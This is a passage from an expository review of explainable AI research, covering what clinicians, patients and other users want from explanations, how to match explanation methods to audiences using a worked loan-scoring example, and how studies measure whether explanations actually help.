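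"Why" questions came up for every product and often ranked at the top. People typically asked them when a system suddenly stopped behaving as expected. Questions about data and output tended to come earlier, when people were deciding whether to use the system. This may be one reason Hoffman and colleagues' interviewees, many of whom had to assess or introduce systems, asked more about how a system worked in general than about single outputs.

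The reason someone asks a question can matter more than the question's category. One designer worked on a tool that predicted late deliveries, and its users asked "why" to find out whether they could do anabout a delay. They could do nothing about bad weather, but one phone call might solve a smaller problem. Liao and colleagues identified five things that affect which questions people ask: their motive, the point they have reached in using the system, the type of algorithm or data, the circumstances of the decision, and the type of user, which covers more than their role.

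The bank's obvious weakness is that designers, all from one company, reported the questions on users' behalf. A follow-up, *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (2021), describes interviews with users themselves, nine doctors and research nurses, about a system that predicts adverse events in patients. Some of their questions came up unprompted in other parts of the conversation. The nine categories also reflect the methods available around 2020, so a team should treat them as a checklist and leave room for other questions.

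### What clinicians want

Medicine is where researchers have most often asked people directly what they want from an explanation. In 2019, Cai and colleagues interviewed pathologists about an AI tool for diagnosing prostate cancer. As Röber and colleagues summarise the study, the pathologists wanted to know not only how accurate the tool was but also whether it was conservative or liberal in its decisions and what data it had learned from, as they would with a new colleague. A pathologist who knows that a colleague tends to see cancer in borderline samples can allow for this in every case, but can't do the same for an AI tool with only a heat map of one sample.

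Clinicians do not agree on the form an explanation should take. Röber and colleagues cite interviews in which ten clinicians valued feature attributions for drawing attention to relevant facts about the patient, but found similar past cases less helpful because patients who look alike can have very different outcomes. Röber and colleagues also interviewed 11 clinicians in the Netherlands themselves, and found signs that attributions could be hard to believe because they were so simple. Outside medicine, one of the IBM designers reported that natural resource analysts found similar cases very useful because they already worked by analogy.

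A doctor may also want an explanation as legal protection. Mansi and Riedl (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems*, showed ten physicians a mock-up of a tool that recommended drug doses. They asked what would make them confident in it and what mistakes the computer or the doctors might make. They deliberately did not mention the law, but legal worries still came up. All ten feared that doctors would follow the tool without thinking, which could count as negligence. One imagined accepting the tool's diagnosis of acid reflux in a patient with chest pain and missing a heart attack.

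Three of the ten physicians were unsure how the tool would affect their usual ways of protecting themselves, such as consulting a specialist and recording the consultation. One worried about having to record a reason for rejecting a recommendation, because a lawyer might later ask which guidelines the doctor had in mind and how well the doctor knew them. Unlike a feature attribution, a useful explanation for these physicians would show the relevant guideline beside the recommendation and make clear how the hospital might use the record of their choice.

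The physicians also judged the screen as a whole. One explained that if the tool failed to list a known risk of a drug, they would distrust everything else on the screen, including information that did not come from the AI. Mansi and Riedl note that doctors often misjudge their legal risk, so designers cannot simply build what doctors ask for. A team would need a lawyer to establish which fears are justified. Ten physicians, most still in training, are enough to reveal such a need but not to show how common it is.

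### What patients want on a label

Patients have usually had less say. *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care* (2026) reports two experiments with 340 US patients. They read labels for an imaginary smartwatch app that uses AI to detect atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to blood clots. In one experiment, each patient saw 16 pairs of labels and chose the device they would trust more and the one they would rather use. The labels varied in eight respects, which allowed the researchers to estimate how much each one raised the chance that patients would choose a device:

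| What the label showed | Trust, percentage points | Willingness to use, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Approval by a regulator | +19.3 | +13.3 |
| High instead of low accuracy | +16.6 | +14.9 |
| A health professional checks the results | +15.5 | +17.9 |
| Advantage over usual care | +14.1 | +15.6 |
| Data sharing only if the patient opts in | +9.0 | +10.9 |
| Endorsement by experts | +7.3 | +9.0 |
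| Testing on outside data | +2.8 | +3.6 |
| Proactive instead of reactive safety checks | no clear effect | no clear effect |

The effects varied widely around these averages, even though the patients all had the same role. The assurance that a professional checks the results raised willingness to use the device by 30 points among patients aged 55 or over, but by only 13 to 14 points among younger ones. Information about regulatory approval raised it by 20 points among patients who were good at reading health information and by 6 points among the others.

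The experiment measured what makes a device attractive, not what patients need to know. Four of the rows (accuracy, data sharing, outside testing and safety checks) compare two versions of the same item, so they show which version patients prefer, not whether they want a label to cover the subject. Outside testing may have had a small effect because few patients know why it matters. A patient whose body differs from those in the training data could have good reason to care about it. None of the eight items explained why the app had raised a particular alarm, so the study can't show how much patients would value such an explanation. Nearly four in five of the patients had a university degree.

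The patients were interested in accuracy, whereas the IBM designers repeatedly ranked questions about performance last. The designers were mainly objecting to bare accuracy or confidence scores, which they doubted a lay user could do anything with. They reported that users asked instead what kinds of mistakes a system made and whether it was good enough for a given purpose. The pathologists' question about conservative and liberal decisions was similar. People in all three groups wanted to know how far they could rely on a system, and they can judge that from a percentage only if they know what to compare it with.

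### How people explain things to one another

Another way to find out what people want is to look at the explanations they give each other. In 2019, the computer scientist Tim Miller (not the Miller who co-wrote *Questioning the AI*) reviewed social science research on these explanations. His review has influenced much of the later work on explainable AI. Three of the properties it attributes to everyday explanations are especially important.

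People usually want contrastive explanations. When they ask why something happened, they want to know why it happened instead of something else. One of Liao and colleagues' informants used LIME on a model that forecast clothing sales, and LIME attributed the poor forecast for a pair of trousers to their boot cut. The informant wanted to know whether a skinny cut would have done better, which the attribution did not show.

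People explain events selectively, picking one or two of many causes, often whatever was unusual. A driver who arrives late may blame last night's snow, but will not mention the length of the road or the number of traffic lights, although both affected the arrival time.

Explanations are social, in that people give them in conversation and build on what the listener already believes. A lender's clerk can say "missed payment" to a colleague, but may first have to tell an applicant that the lender takes missed payments into account. The applicant can then ask a follow-up question.

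A bar chart of SHAP values does poorly by Miller's standards. It contrasts the applicant with a reference such as the average applicant, but the applicant may be thinking of a neighbour who got a loan. The chart is not selective if it shows every input, and it is the same for every reader. Still, people may not prefer an explanation with Miller's properties, because they may expect something different from a bank's computer than from a friend.

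### Six explanations of one refusal

Ahn, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, tested the first two properties. They recruited 839 US adults online in 2022 and analysed the answers of 698. Each participant read one of six scenarios: a refused loan, a navigation app that predicts a late arrival, a medical warning, a medical all-clear, a good film recommendation or a bad one. The participant then ranked six explanations of that result. For the loan, they amounted to this:

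| Style | What the applicant learns |
|---|---|
| Complete | All the causes, including credit history and score, savings, lack of a job and income, sex and marital status |
| Counterfactual | A job with an income above $40,000 could have secured the loan |
| Contrast with another person | An approved customer had a job and earned $32,500 more |
| Contrast with the past | Two years ago you had a job and an income above $40,000, and you got a loan |
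| Similar case in full | The most similar refused customer also had no job or income, and resembled you in most other ways |
| Similar case, differences only | The most similar refused customer had a credit score 150 points lower, slightly more credit, and was single |

Across all scenarios, participants ranked the complete explanation highest for detail, understandability, usefulness, trust and overall preference. They ranked the explanation that showed only how a similar case differed lowest on all five. People found it harder to pick out the important information in the complete explanation than in most of the others, but it helped them most in understanding the decision. They apparently accepted some extra reading in return for more information.

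The loan was the exception, where the counterfactual and the contrast with an approved customer were the most popular. For the late arrival, the contrast with the past did about as well as the complete explanation, as did the contrast with another person for the medical warning. Contrast did best when the news was bad and the reader might be able to do something about it. These results suggest the opposite of what Ahn and colleagues write in their discussion, that contrast works less well when time is short or when there is a winning and a losing outcome.

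For the question bank, the IBM designers could recall only three user questions about what would change an output. This may be partly because their products mostly supported analysts and other professionals, who have less reason to ask how to get a different result than someone just refused a loan. Liao and colleagues suggest another reason, that few products offered such explanations and people may not ask for something they have never seen.

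Participants' comments show that the choice of comparison matters. Fourteen disliked comparison with other people in general and 13 disliked any comparison, while 17 liked comparison with people who were typical or similar to them. Thirty-two people in the loan and film scenarios objected to the content, calling details such as sex, age or marital status useless or irrelevant, and some were worried about profiling.

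These objections reveal a problem with the design. Each scenario had only one text per style, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the style from the effect of the facts mentioned. The complete explanation of the refusal mentioned that the applicant was a single woman, whereas the counterfactual mentioned only work and income, which many participants already believed to be decisive. The counterfactual may have done better because it left out her sex and marital status.

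The study is also only a partial test of Miller's account. The "complete" text listed fewer than ten facts, which makes it highly selective compared with a model that uses hundreds of inputs. Participants could not ask questions, so the study did not test the social property. Above all, they ranked explanations of something that had happened to an imaginary person. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that they measured perceived understanding, which may differ from actual understanding. The results do count against any rule that lay people always want a short contrastive explanation.

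### When people do not want an explanation

All these studies either showed people an explanation or asked them about one. Outside a study, people may not look for one. Only about half of Hoffman and colleagues' interviewees wanted explanations or felt they needed better ones, which surprised the researchers. Some were content to rely on a trusted engineer or on their own experience with a system. Designers at IBM reported that doctors cared most about not having their work interrupted.

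In *Not All Explanations Are Sought*, Beretta and Rinzivillo (2026) argue that it is normal for people not to seek an explanation. They draw on Tali Sharot and Cass Sunstein's theory that people decide whether to seek information by considering whether it will help them act, how it will make them feel, and whether it will improve their understanding of something they care about. According to the theory, people are indifferent to information if its expected value is zero and avoid it if the value is negative. For example, a user of a financial planning assistant might skip the section on its limitations because reading it would cause anxiety.

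People can misjudge all three. A clerk who trusts the scoring system too much will see little use in checking its reasons. Someone who has worked with an assistant for weeks may wrongly believe they know how it behaves. A user may also make the opposite mistake and keep asking why a system forecasts a bad outcome, believing that understanding the forecast will help prevent it, when the outcome depends on events that nobody in the conversation can influence.

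*Not All Explanations Are Sought* is a position paper with no new data. The biases it lists are well documented in psychology, but the paper does not measure how often they keep people from reading an AI system's explanations. Indifference to an explanation can also be sensible, such as when the triage nurse and the tool already agree that a patient cannot wait.

If Beretta and Rinzivillo are right, interviews about what people want can miss a need for explanation, because the clerk who trusts the system too much will also tell an interviewer that no explanation is necessary. A design team can discover this excessive trust only by watching the clerk handle cases in which the score is wrong. It then has to decide whether to interrupt the clerk with an explanation they did not ask for. For an applicant who is afraid to read the reasons for a refusal, the lender can make the explanation easy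 to find later and let the applicant choose when to read it.

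## How should the audience decide the method?

Developers often choose an explanation method because it is convenient. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project in which they had used such a method. Eighteen had chosen it because it was easy to implement or well documented, 16 because it was popular, and 10 because rigorous research supported it (they could give several reasons). Fifteen had trouble explaining the results to end users. The sample is small, and people who like these methods may have been more willing to take part. Still, the trouble is unsurprising if developers choose a method before considering who will read the results.

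### From an audience to a method

A team that begins with the audience reaches the method only at the third of seven steps.

1. Name the audience, its task and what it already knows. "Clinicians" is too broad, because a senior cardiologist and an overworked junior doctor differ in knowledge and time. Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, add that choosing one audience leaves others out, so the team should also note whom it has excluded. Teams that skip this step tend to explain the model to people like themselves.

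2. Write down the question the audience will ask, in its own words. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026), a survey, recommends stating the objective first because the methods calculate different quantities and can disagree. If a SHAP chart and a LIME chart conflict, a team without a question can't tell which to show, or whether both are right about different things.

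3. List the methods that could answer the question, including simple facts such as an error rate. Otherwise an applicant who wants to know how to get the loan may receive a SHAP chart, just because the team already had the software for it.

| The audience's question | What could answer it |
|---|---|
| Why this score and not a typical one? | A feature attribution with a stated reference |
| What would have changed the result? | A counterfactual |
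| When can I count on the same result? | A rule |
| What happened in cases like this? | Similar past cases |
| How often is the system wrong about such cases? | An error rate for similar scores |
| How does it work in general? | An interpretable model, or a summary of an opaque one |
| Does it disadvantage one group? | Results compared between groups |

4. Strike out any method that is unfaithful for this model or too slow for the task. Dhar and colleagues note that LIME and Kernel SHAP often run the model hundreds of times for one explanation. Faithfulness needs its own test. Dehghani, Thakker and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centered Explainable AI for TinyML Edge Devices*, compared 67 ways of drawing a heat map for a network that classifies skin lesions. One of them shrank the map to a single cell covering the whole image. It scored a perfect 1.00 for stability, because it did not change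 when the image changed slightly, but only 0.05 for fidelity, which depends on how much the output changes when the regions ranked highest are blurred or restored. A team that checked only stability could have picked a map that showed nothing.

5. Choose the form, such as a number, a chart, a sentence or a tool to explore. One attribution can become a bar chart for a developer and a sentence for a patient. If the team accepts the software's default, the audience gets the form that developers find readable.

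6. Test the explanation with the audience on its real task, and include cases in which the system is wrong. Only 4 of the 34 people in the survey had run a user study. Without one, a team knows only that its own members find the explanation clear.

7. Revise by going back to the step that failed. If people misread the explanation, the form is probably at fault. If they understand it but still don't know what to do, the team may have written down the wrong question. If no faithful method is readable enough, the model may have to change. A team that tests but does not revise has only documented the problem.

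### Four explanations of the loan model

The loan model's formula is simple enough for a person to follow, but different audiences still need different explanations of the model. *GFGE* (2026), which proposes a framework for explanation methods, points out more generally that a transparent model does not automatically meet its recipient's needs.

Suppose the developer has heard complaints about absurdly low scores. The developer knows the formula and can run the model at will, and the question is whether the software works as intended in every case. One applicant's counterfactual would be of little use. Attributions for all of last month's applications, sorted by size, are more promising, and for a linear model they are exact and take almost no time to compute. The developer receives the formula and this finding:

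> Income contributes −70 points in 14 applications. In all 14, the income field is empty.

The software had read an empty field as an income of 0, which gave 2 × (0 − 35) = −70. The developer would not have found this bug by reading the formula, because the error was in the data.

The loan officer knows lending but not machine learning, and has a few minutes to decide whether a refusal should stand. The question is how far to rely on this score for this person. Similar past cases would take too long to compare, so the team strikes them out and puts an error rate and one contribution on the screen:

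> The applicant scored 35, and we lend at 40 or above. Of 100 past borrowers with scores near 35, 20 did not repay. One missed payment lowered the applicant's score by 10 points. The score doesn't account for why the applicant missed it.

The last sentence shows the officer where their own knowledge can help. If the payment failed because of a bank's mistake, the officer has a reason to overrule the score. Without such a sentence, people may not know what a score leaves out. COMPAS, the re-arrest tool, does not factor in how serious the current crime is, so judges have to allow for that themselves, and Rudin suspects that many do not know this.

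The refused applicant knows their own finances but can't query the model, and asks what would have secured the loan. That question calls for counterfactuals. The team strikes out the one about the missed payment, which nobody can undo, and writes a letter:

> Your application scored 35 points, and we lend at 40 or more. We used an income of €30,000, a debt of €5,000 and one missed payment. With the other figures unchanged, a debt of €3,330 or an income of €32,500 would have been enough. An income of €31,000 together with a debt of €4,000 would also have been enough.

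Listing the inputs also lets the applicant notice if one is wrong. The letter doesn't help an applicant who suspects discrimination, because that is a question for the auditor.

No explanation of a single case can answer it. Discrimination is a pattern across cases, and every applicant's letter would truthfully mention income, debt and missed payments, whichever group the applicant belonged to. The auditor needs results for whole groups, and so needs to know who belongs to which group, which is not among the model's inputs. Suppose the 100 past borrowers with scores near 35 came from two groups:

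| | Borrowers | Did not repay |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 50 | 14 (28 per cent) |
| Group B | 50 | 6 (12 per cent) |

The officer's figure of one in five is an average, so it doesn't show this difference. At the same score, people in group B are safer borrowers, yet the lender refuses both groups alike. With only 50 people in each group, chance could account for part of the gap, so the auditor would ask for more years of data. If the gap persists, the auditor could recalculate all the scores, leaving out one input at a time, to see which contributes to it.

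An auditor also has to distinguish between a model that uses a characteristic such as race and a model whose results differ between groups. According to Rudin, the news organisation ProPublica built a linear approximation of COMPAS that included race, then accused COMPAS itself of depending on race. Rudin objects that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not use race as an input. An auditor can compare results between groups without knowing whether COMPAS uses race.

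### What the published procedures offer

Several published procedures cover parts of this route. Dhar and colleagues ask who needs the explanation, what it should explain and how to deliver it. Technical specification TS 6254, from ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC, 2025), defines explainability in terms of "a given human audience" and catalogues methods and their properties. *XAI Desiderata for Trustworthy AI* (Krutský, Němeček and colleagues) links six requirements to the uses that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk and to the roles of the people involved. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues, 2026) starts from users' mental models, the ideas they already have about how to judge something. Dehghani and colleagues weigh the quality of explanations against the limits of a small medical device.

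| Procedure | Input | Output | Did users test it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dhar and colleagues | One of four roles, with its knowledge and goal | A method and a format, as starting points | No, only an imagined hospital case |
| ISO/IEC | Ten kinds of stakeholder, properties of their needs, technical constraints | A catalogue to select from | Not applicable: a specification, not a study |
| Krutský and colleagues | A high-risk use and one of four roles | The requirements, out of six, that matter most | No, only an example about exam supervision |
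| Naveed and colleagues | A classifier, and interviews about how people judge for themselves | Explanations in plain language | Yes: 166 people compared them with another kind |
| Dehghani and colleagues | A model, a profile of goals and a hardware profile | A shortlist of heat-map methods | No clinicians and no physical device |

Dhar and colleagues match SHAP and LIME to developers and auditors, and counterfactuals to people who use or are subject to a system's decisions. But in their own example, a clinician receives SHAP values for a patient's risk of returning to hospital, because the hospital needs a cheap way to explain individual cases. Dhar and colleagues use a bar chart and a sentence to make the values readable. The example supports their warning that the matches are only starting points, since the hospital's budget was enough reason to depart from one.

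Krutský and colleagues' requirements are faithfulness, robustness, intuitiveness, verifiability, actionability and scalability. Faithfulness always applies. For a refused applicant who wants a different result, their flowchart adds intuitiveness, verifiability and actionability, and a counterfactual letter does well on all of these. For the auditor, it adds verifiability, actionability and scalability. But their framework doesn't cover whether to explain one case or the whole model, so a team could follow the flowchart and still give the auditor a single applicant's counterfactual. ISO/IEC list auditors among the stakeholders but put fairness frameworks out of scope. A team using either document therefore needs to be willing to conclude, at the third step, that answering the question takes something other than an explanation.

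Dehghani and colleagues consider the audience too late for it to make much difference. In their method, two language models propose heat-map methods for a "clinical", a "balanced" or a device-oriented profile, and fixed rules remove those that would not fit into the 184 kilobytes of working memory left on an assumed chip. The same plain heat map was a main choice for all three profiles. Because the researchers had already settled on heat maps, no profile could have led to another kind of explanation, such as a sentence or an error rate.

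Naveed and colleagues began by asking ten people to think aloud while judging whether online reviews were fake. The participants relied on cues such as coherence, detail and the reviewer's apparent motive. The researchers then instructed ChatGPT to classify reviews and explain the results in those terms. On a scale from −2 to +2, 166 online shoppers preferred these texts to highlighted words by 1.33 for satisfaction and 0.83 for mental effort. However, the highlights came from a different classifier. ChatGPT had also classified every review in the test correctly, so the ratings do not show whether the shoppers would have noticed a mistake.

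In *Towards Automated Human-Centered Recommendation of Explainable AI Solutions*, Breuer and Albayrak first tried to match audiences to methods with a structured database, but kept finding combinations of model and audience that it did not cover. They switched to a language model that turns free-text answers about an audience's knowledge, tasks and goals into a recommended method with design advice. They judged its advice themselves on two imagined scenarios, aided by automatic measures. If a database cannot cover the combinations, a team has to work through the steps for its own case.

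### Explaining an opaque model or replacing it

When a model is opaque, the fourth step may rule out every method on the list. Rudin would avoid the problem by using an interpretable model, for practical reasons as well as for faithfulness. A judge who can read a model can see what it leaves out. Developers who add an explanation to an opaque model have two models to troubleshoot. Simple models also have fewer inputs to mistype. If 1 per cent of entries contain a typing error, more than half of all COMPAS forms, which have 130 or more factors, will contain at least one, compared with 3 per cent of forms for a model with three inputs. Rudin adds that companies have a commercial reason to prefer opaque models, because it is hard to charge for each use of a rule that anyone can apply.

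Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, reply that an explanation can be useful without reproducing a model's reasoning. Human experts often explain their judgements in ways that don't match how they reached them, and scientists learn from idealised models that are literally false. The paper also cites an experiment by Senoner and colleagues on finding lung lesions in X-rays. Radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with an AI system and heat maps than with the system alone, and better at overruling it when it was wrong. In other studies the paper cites, explanations made no difference or made decisions worse.

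The X-ray result is good evidence that post-hoc explanations can be useful. It does not refute Rudin, because the experiment tested an opaque model with and without heat maps but did not test an interpretable model. The comparison with human experts is also imperfect, since a colleague can question an expert whose explanation seems wrong.

*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) overstates the case against post-hoc explanations when it describes them as having "no formal connection to the original model". These methods can mislead, but Grad-CAM uses the network's gradients, and exact Shapley values follow from the model's outputs once someone has chosen the value function.

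The two sides have since moved closer. Moshkovitz and colleagues, who include Rudin, still prefer interpretable models where feasible, but accept that post-hoc methods are often the only tools for large language models. The lender's data suit an interpretable model, so the lender should try one first and move to an opaque model only if measurements show a gain in accuracy that matters. A team that works with photographs or free text may not be able to use an interpretable model, so the tests of faithfulness and of use are even more important there.

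### Conflicting needs, and one explanation or several

The four loan explanations coexist easily because each goes to a different person, but conflicts arise when several people depend on the same model. The developer may want to retrain the loan model every month to keep it accurate, while an applicant who is paying off debt needs the €3,330 limit to stay the same. Better wording can't resolve this conflict, so the lender has to keep the rule fixed for a time or promise to honour the limit given in the applicant's letter.

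Dhar and colleagues warn that developers typically get extensive access to a model while the people it affects get vague reasons. When needs conflict, the team can prioritise whoever has no other way to get the information, which in the lender's case is the applicant.

A layered explanation shows everyone the same page, with a short answer at the top and more detail below for those who want it. It lets an applicant or their adviser see what the officer sees. But many readers will read only the short answer, which cannot answer four different questions. Separate explanations fit the questions better but can contradict one another. An officer's screen might list the missed payment as the main reason while the letter lists income, because two developers chose different reference applicants.

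One solution is to write a separate text for each audience from a single record. The system in *Who Are You Explaining To?* (2026) keeps the feature attributions fixed and writes a different explanation of them for each audience. For patients, it puts things they can change ahead of inputs that counted for more. The paper calls for larger tests with people. A lender's record would also have to include the inputs and the version of the formula, because nobody could work out the €3,330 limit from the contributions of −10, −3 and −10 alone.

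### When an explanation helps people game the system

A letter that states the limits could help a dishonest applicant, who might claim an income of €32,500 or pay off some debt with an undeclared loan from a friend. An applicant who actually reduces their debt is probably more likely to repay, so telling them how to qualify also benefits the lender. The risk therefore depends on how easily people can change an input without changing what it is supposed to measure. The lender can check incomes by asking for payslips, which works whether or not applicants know the limit.

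Keeping an income limit secret offers little protection if people can apply as often as they like. Someone who knows the limit lies between €0 and €100,000 could halve the range with each trial application and narrow it to about €100 after ten. The secrecy would then mainly harm honest people who apply once.

Some of the people a fraud detection system assesses are trying to deceive it, and a warning sign may stop working once they know about it. The operator could therefore give an auditor the full details but tell suspects only the general reasons. Innocent suspects would then have less information to defend themselves with, which makes the auditor's access more important.

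### How far an explanation may simplify

All four loan explanations leave something out. A team may select, reorder and reword what the model did, but each of these changes can introduce mistakes. In Dhar and colleagues' hospital example, the chart lists a recent emergency admission, low sodium and high blood pressure as the main reasons for a patient's high risk. The sentence they suggest adding lists the emergency visit, low sodium and multiple earlier readmissions, so a doctor who read only the sentence would not learn that high blood pressure was a main reason.

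Leaving out a condition can be just as harmful. Without the words "with the other figures unchanged" in the letter, an applicant might borrow €2,000 for a training course that raises their income to €33,000. Their debt would be €7,000, and their score would be 66 − 21 − 10 = 35, the same as before. A team can look for such problems by showing people the short version, asking what they would do next, and running the model on the result. If people who follow the advice would still be refused, the team has cut too much.

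Naveed and colleagues go further, arguing that an explanation need not be faithful to help people make sense of an output. They based their instructions to ChatGPT on how shoppers reason, not on how the classifier worked. They also recognise the danger of a persuasive explanation that nobody can vouch for, and propose that explanations should fit both the model and evidence that people can check. Their study did not test whether the explanations fit the model.

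Moshkovitz and colleagues allow that faithfulness may be unnecessary when someone only wants to know whether to rely on an output. An error rate can meet that need without reasons. An invented reason is riskier, because people may apply it elsewhere. If an explanation wrongly attributes the classifier's output to awkward grammar, a shopper may start to distrust honest reviews by people writing in a second language.

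## How can one tell whether an explanation has helped?

A loan officer can find a SHAP chart clear, predict the model's decisions from it and still refuse loans to the wrong people. A team therefore has to decide what counts as help, and whom to test the explanation on, before testing it.

### Three levels of test

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, distinguish three levels:

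- Without people. A computer scores the explanation on some property, such as length or faithfulness. This is cheap, and suits methods that are too new to try on anyone.
- With people on a simple task. Lay volunteers might predict the output of a toy model, for example. Researchers can recruit many of them and control the conditions, which suits general questions, such as what kind of explanation people can follow in a hurry.
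- With real users on their real task, such as doctors diagnosing patients. This gives the most direct evidence for that setting, but is slow and expensive. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend also measuring how much an explanation written by a person would help, as a standard of comparison.

When researchers test explanations without people, they assume that the property they score matters to people. A higher faithfulness score matters to loan officers only if they do better with more faithful explanations, and only a test on people can establish whether they do.

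Machine learning researchers rarely run user studies. In the most recent count, Moshkovitz and colleagues examined 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Only 11 per cent included a user study, while 56 per cent claimed to test faithfulness. The researchers used a language model to do the count, and its answers matched theirs on 22 of the 25 they checked. The count left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common.

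Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found a much lower figure, 128 of 18,254 papers. But they read only the 253 papers whose titles or abstracts contained phrases such as "user evaluation", and counted all the others as untested, so the true share is probably higher. Even among these 128 papers, thirteen did not report how many people took part, and many of the tests consisted only of asking participants whether they thought the method was explainable.

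### What to measure

Five measures come up most often. For the loan officer, they would work like this:

| Measure | What a good result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction: officers rate the explanation | They are willing to read and use it | Whether they understood it |
| Predicting the output: officers see a case and its explanation, and predict the model's decision | They have learned how the model tends to behave | Whether they would notice a wrong decision |
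| Spotting errors: officers mark the outputs they believe are wrong | They can catch mistakes | Whether they also reject correct outputs |
| Decision accuracy: researchers count the correct final decisions | Officer and system together decide well | Whether the officer contributed anything |
| Confidence that matches accuracy: officers state how sure they are | They know when to ask for a second opinion | Whether they are often right, since someone who guesses and admits it does perfectly |

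Asking people to predict the output, which researchers call forward simulation, works as a test only if they cannot see the output. Counterfactual simulation, a variant in which people say what would have to change for the output to be different, suits the refused applicant better. An applicant who has understood the lender's letter should answer that a debt of €3,330 would have led to approval.

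To measure decision accuracy, researchers need to know the right answer. A lender learns whether its borrowers repaid, but never finds out whether the people it refused would have. A test on past loans therefore leaves out the people most affected by wrong refusals.

When people's confidence matches their accuracy, they are right in about 80 per cent of the decisions they are 80 per cent sure about. Researchers can measure confidence with a proper scoring rule, so that nobody can expect a better score by misstating their confidence. One such rule squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong) and deducts the result from the score. An officer who is 80 per cent sure and says so expects to lose 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16 points. Claiming certainty would raise the expected loss to 0.20.

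### Liking an explanation and understanding it

Satisfaction is the easiest of these measures to collect, and it would be enough if people reliably preferred the explanations that helped them. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* with 200 people, who predicted how a simulated AI system would classify curves. A peak in one stretch of the curve meant class A, and a dip there meant class B. Because the curves had other peaks and dips of similar size, participants needed a heat map to find the right stretch. The heat map marked it correctly for some participants, but for others the researchers shifted the map so that it overlapped with the right stretch by only 85, 70 or 55 per cent. Everyone practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted 20 more without it.

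With the correct heat map, participants got 69 per cent of the predictions right, and 59 per cent of participants agreed that they understood how the system worked. At the lowest overlap, they got 52.5 per cent right, hardly better than chance, but 37 per cent still agreed. Participants' ratings of the explanations were somewhat related to how well they predicted, but only when the heat map was correct. The ratings were therefore least informative when the heat map was wrong, which is when a team would most need a warning.

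The experiment also suggests that developers who raise a faithfulness score slightly may not be helping anyone. Accuracy was 54 per cent with an overlap of 70 per cent and 62.5 per cent with an overlap of 85, but the difference between 85 and 100 was inconclusive. Even with a correct heat map, only 23 of 51 people predicted at least 16 of the 20 curves, and only 12 of those 23 could describe the rule. Everyone had a heat map, so the results do not show whether a poor one is worse than none.

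Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, taught chess tactics online with a program that recommended moves. One group received useful explanations ("This forks the king and rook with your pawn"), another received empty ones ("This move is the most advantageous"), and a third received none. Participants then solved puzzles without help. The group given useful explanations scored 0.129 on average, and the group given empty ones scored 0.102. The score combines moves and time, so 0.129 corresponds to two correct moves in about 30 seconds and 0.102 to two correct moves in about 48 seconds. Yet the groups did not differ significantly in satisfaction.

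The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that most explanations raise satisfaction whatever their quality. The data do not support this, because people who got no explanation were about as satisfied as the rest. However, with around 30 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest difference in satisfaction. People who got the useful explanations did not score significantly better than those who got none, who averaged 0.110.

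Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026) scored causal discrimination, the ability to tell a real effect from a misleading association, separately from subjective experience. They gave 240 people two cause-and-effect diagrams, one about private tutoring and one about interest rates. Half read a plain text about each diagram, and half a story of similar length with the same core facts. Six questions then tested their reasoning. For example, if tutoring takes time from sleep and tiredness lowers test scores, an analyst who compares only pupils with equal sleep will misjudge the total effect of tutoring.

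Readers felt more present in the situation with the story than without it, rating their presence at 5.77 against 5.22 on a seven-point scale, a clear difference. They also answered more questions correctly, at 91.5 per cent against 87.9 per cent, but the main statistical test of this difference was inconclusive. The estimated odds of a correct answer were 1.55 times as high with the story, with a plausible range from 0.34 to 7.10. A secondary analysis did find a benefit.

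Deng and colleagues show how to score liking and understanding separately, but their results are only weak evidence that the two diverge. Both scores moved in the same direction, and ratings of vividness and trust hardly changed. More than three quarters of participants answered every question correctly, which left little room for improvement. The texts also explained diagrams rather than the outputs of an AI system.

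A study that measures satisfaction alone can be hard to interpret. In *Explaining AI Without Code*, Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026) had ten novices and ten experts use three explanation methods in a tool for building models without programming. At least 80 per cent completed each task, and the novices tended to be more satisfied. This may be because the explanations suited them better or because they noticed fewer gaps. A prediction task could have helped to distinguish these possibilities.

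### Switching to right advice and resisting wrong advice

Someone who decides with a system's advice should follow it when it is right and reject it when it is wrong, which is known as appropriate reliance. Following wrong advice is overreliance. It is not enough to count how often people end up agreeing with correct advice, because many would have made the same decision anyway. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore ask people to decide once before they see the advice and once after. They calculate two rates from the cases in which person and system disagree at first:

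- Relative AI reliance: of the cases in which the person was wrong and the advice right, the share in which the person switched.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases in which the person was right and the advice wrong, the share in which the person resisted.

Suppose loan officers make 100 decisions. On their own they get 60 right, while the system gets 80 right. Both are right in 50 cases and both are wrong in 10. Only the system is right in another 30, and only the officers are right in the remaining 10. The officers keep their decision whenever the system agrees with it.

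| | Without an explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Switch to correct advice | 24 of 30 (80 per cent) | 27 of 30 (90 per cent) |
| Resist wrong advice | 4 of 10 (40 per cent) | 2 of 10 (20 per cent) |
| Net gain in correct decisions | 24 − 6 = 18 | 27 − 8 = 19 |
| Correct decisions in the end | 78 | 79 |

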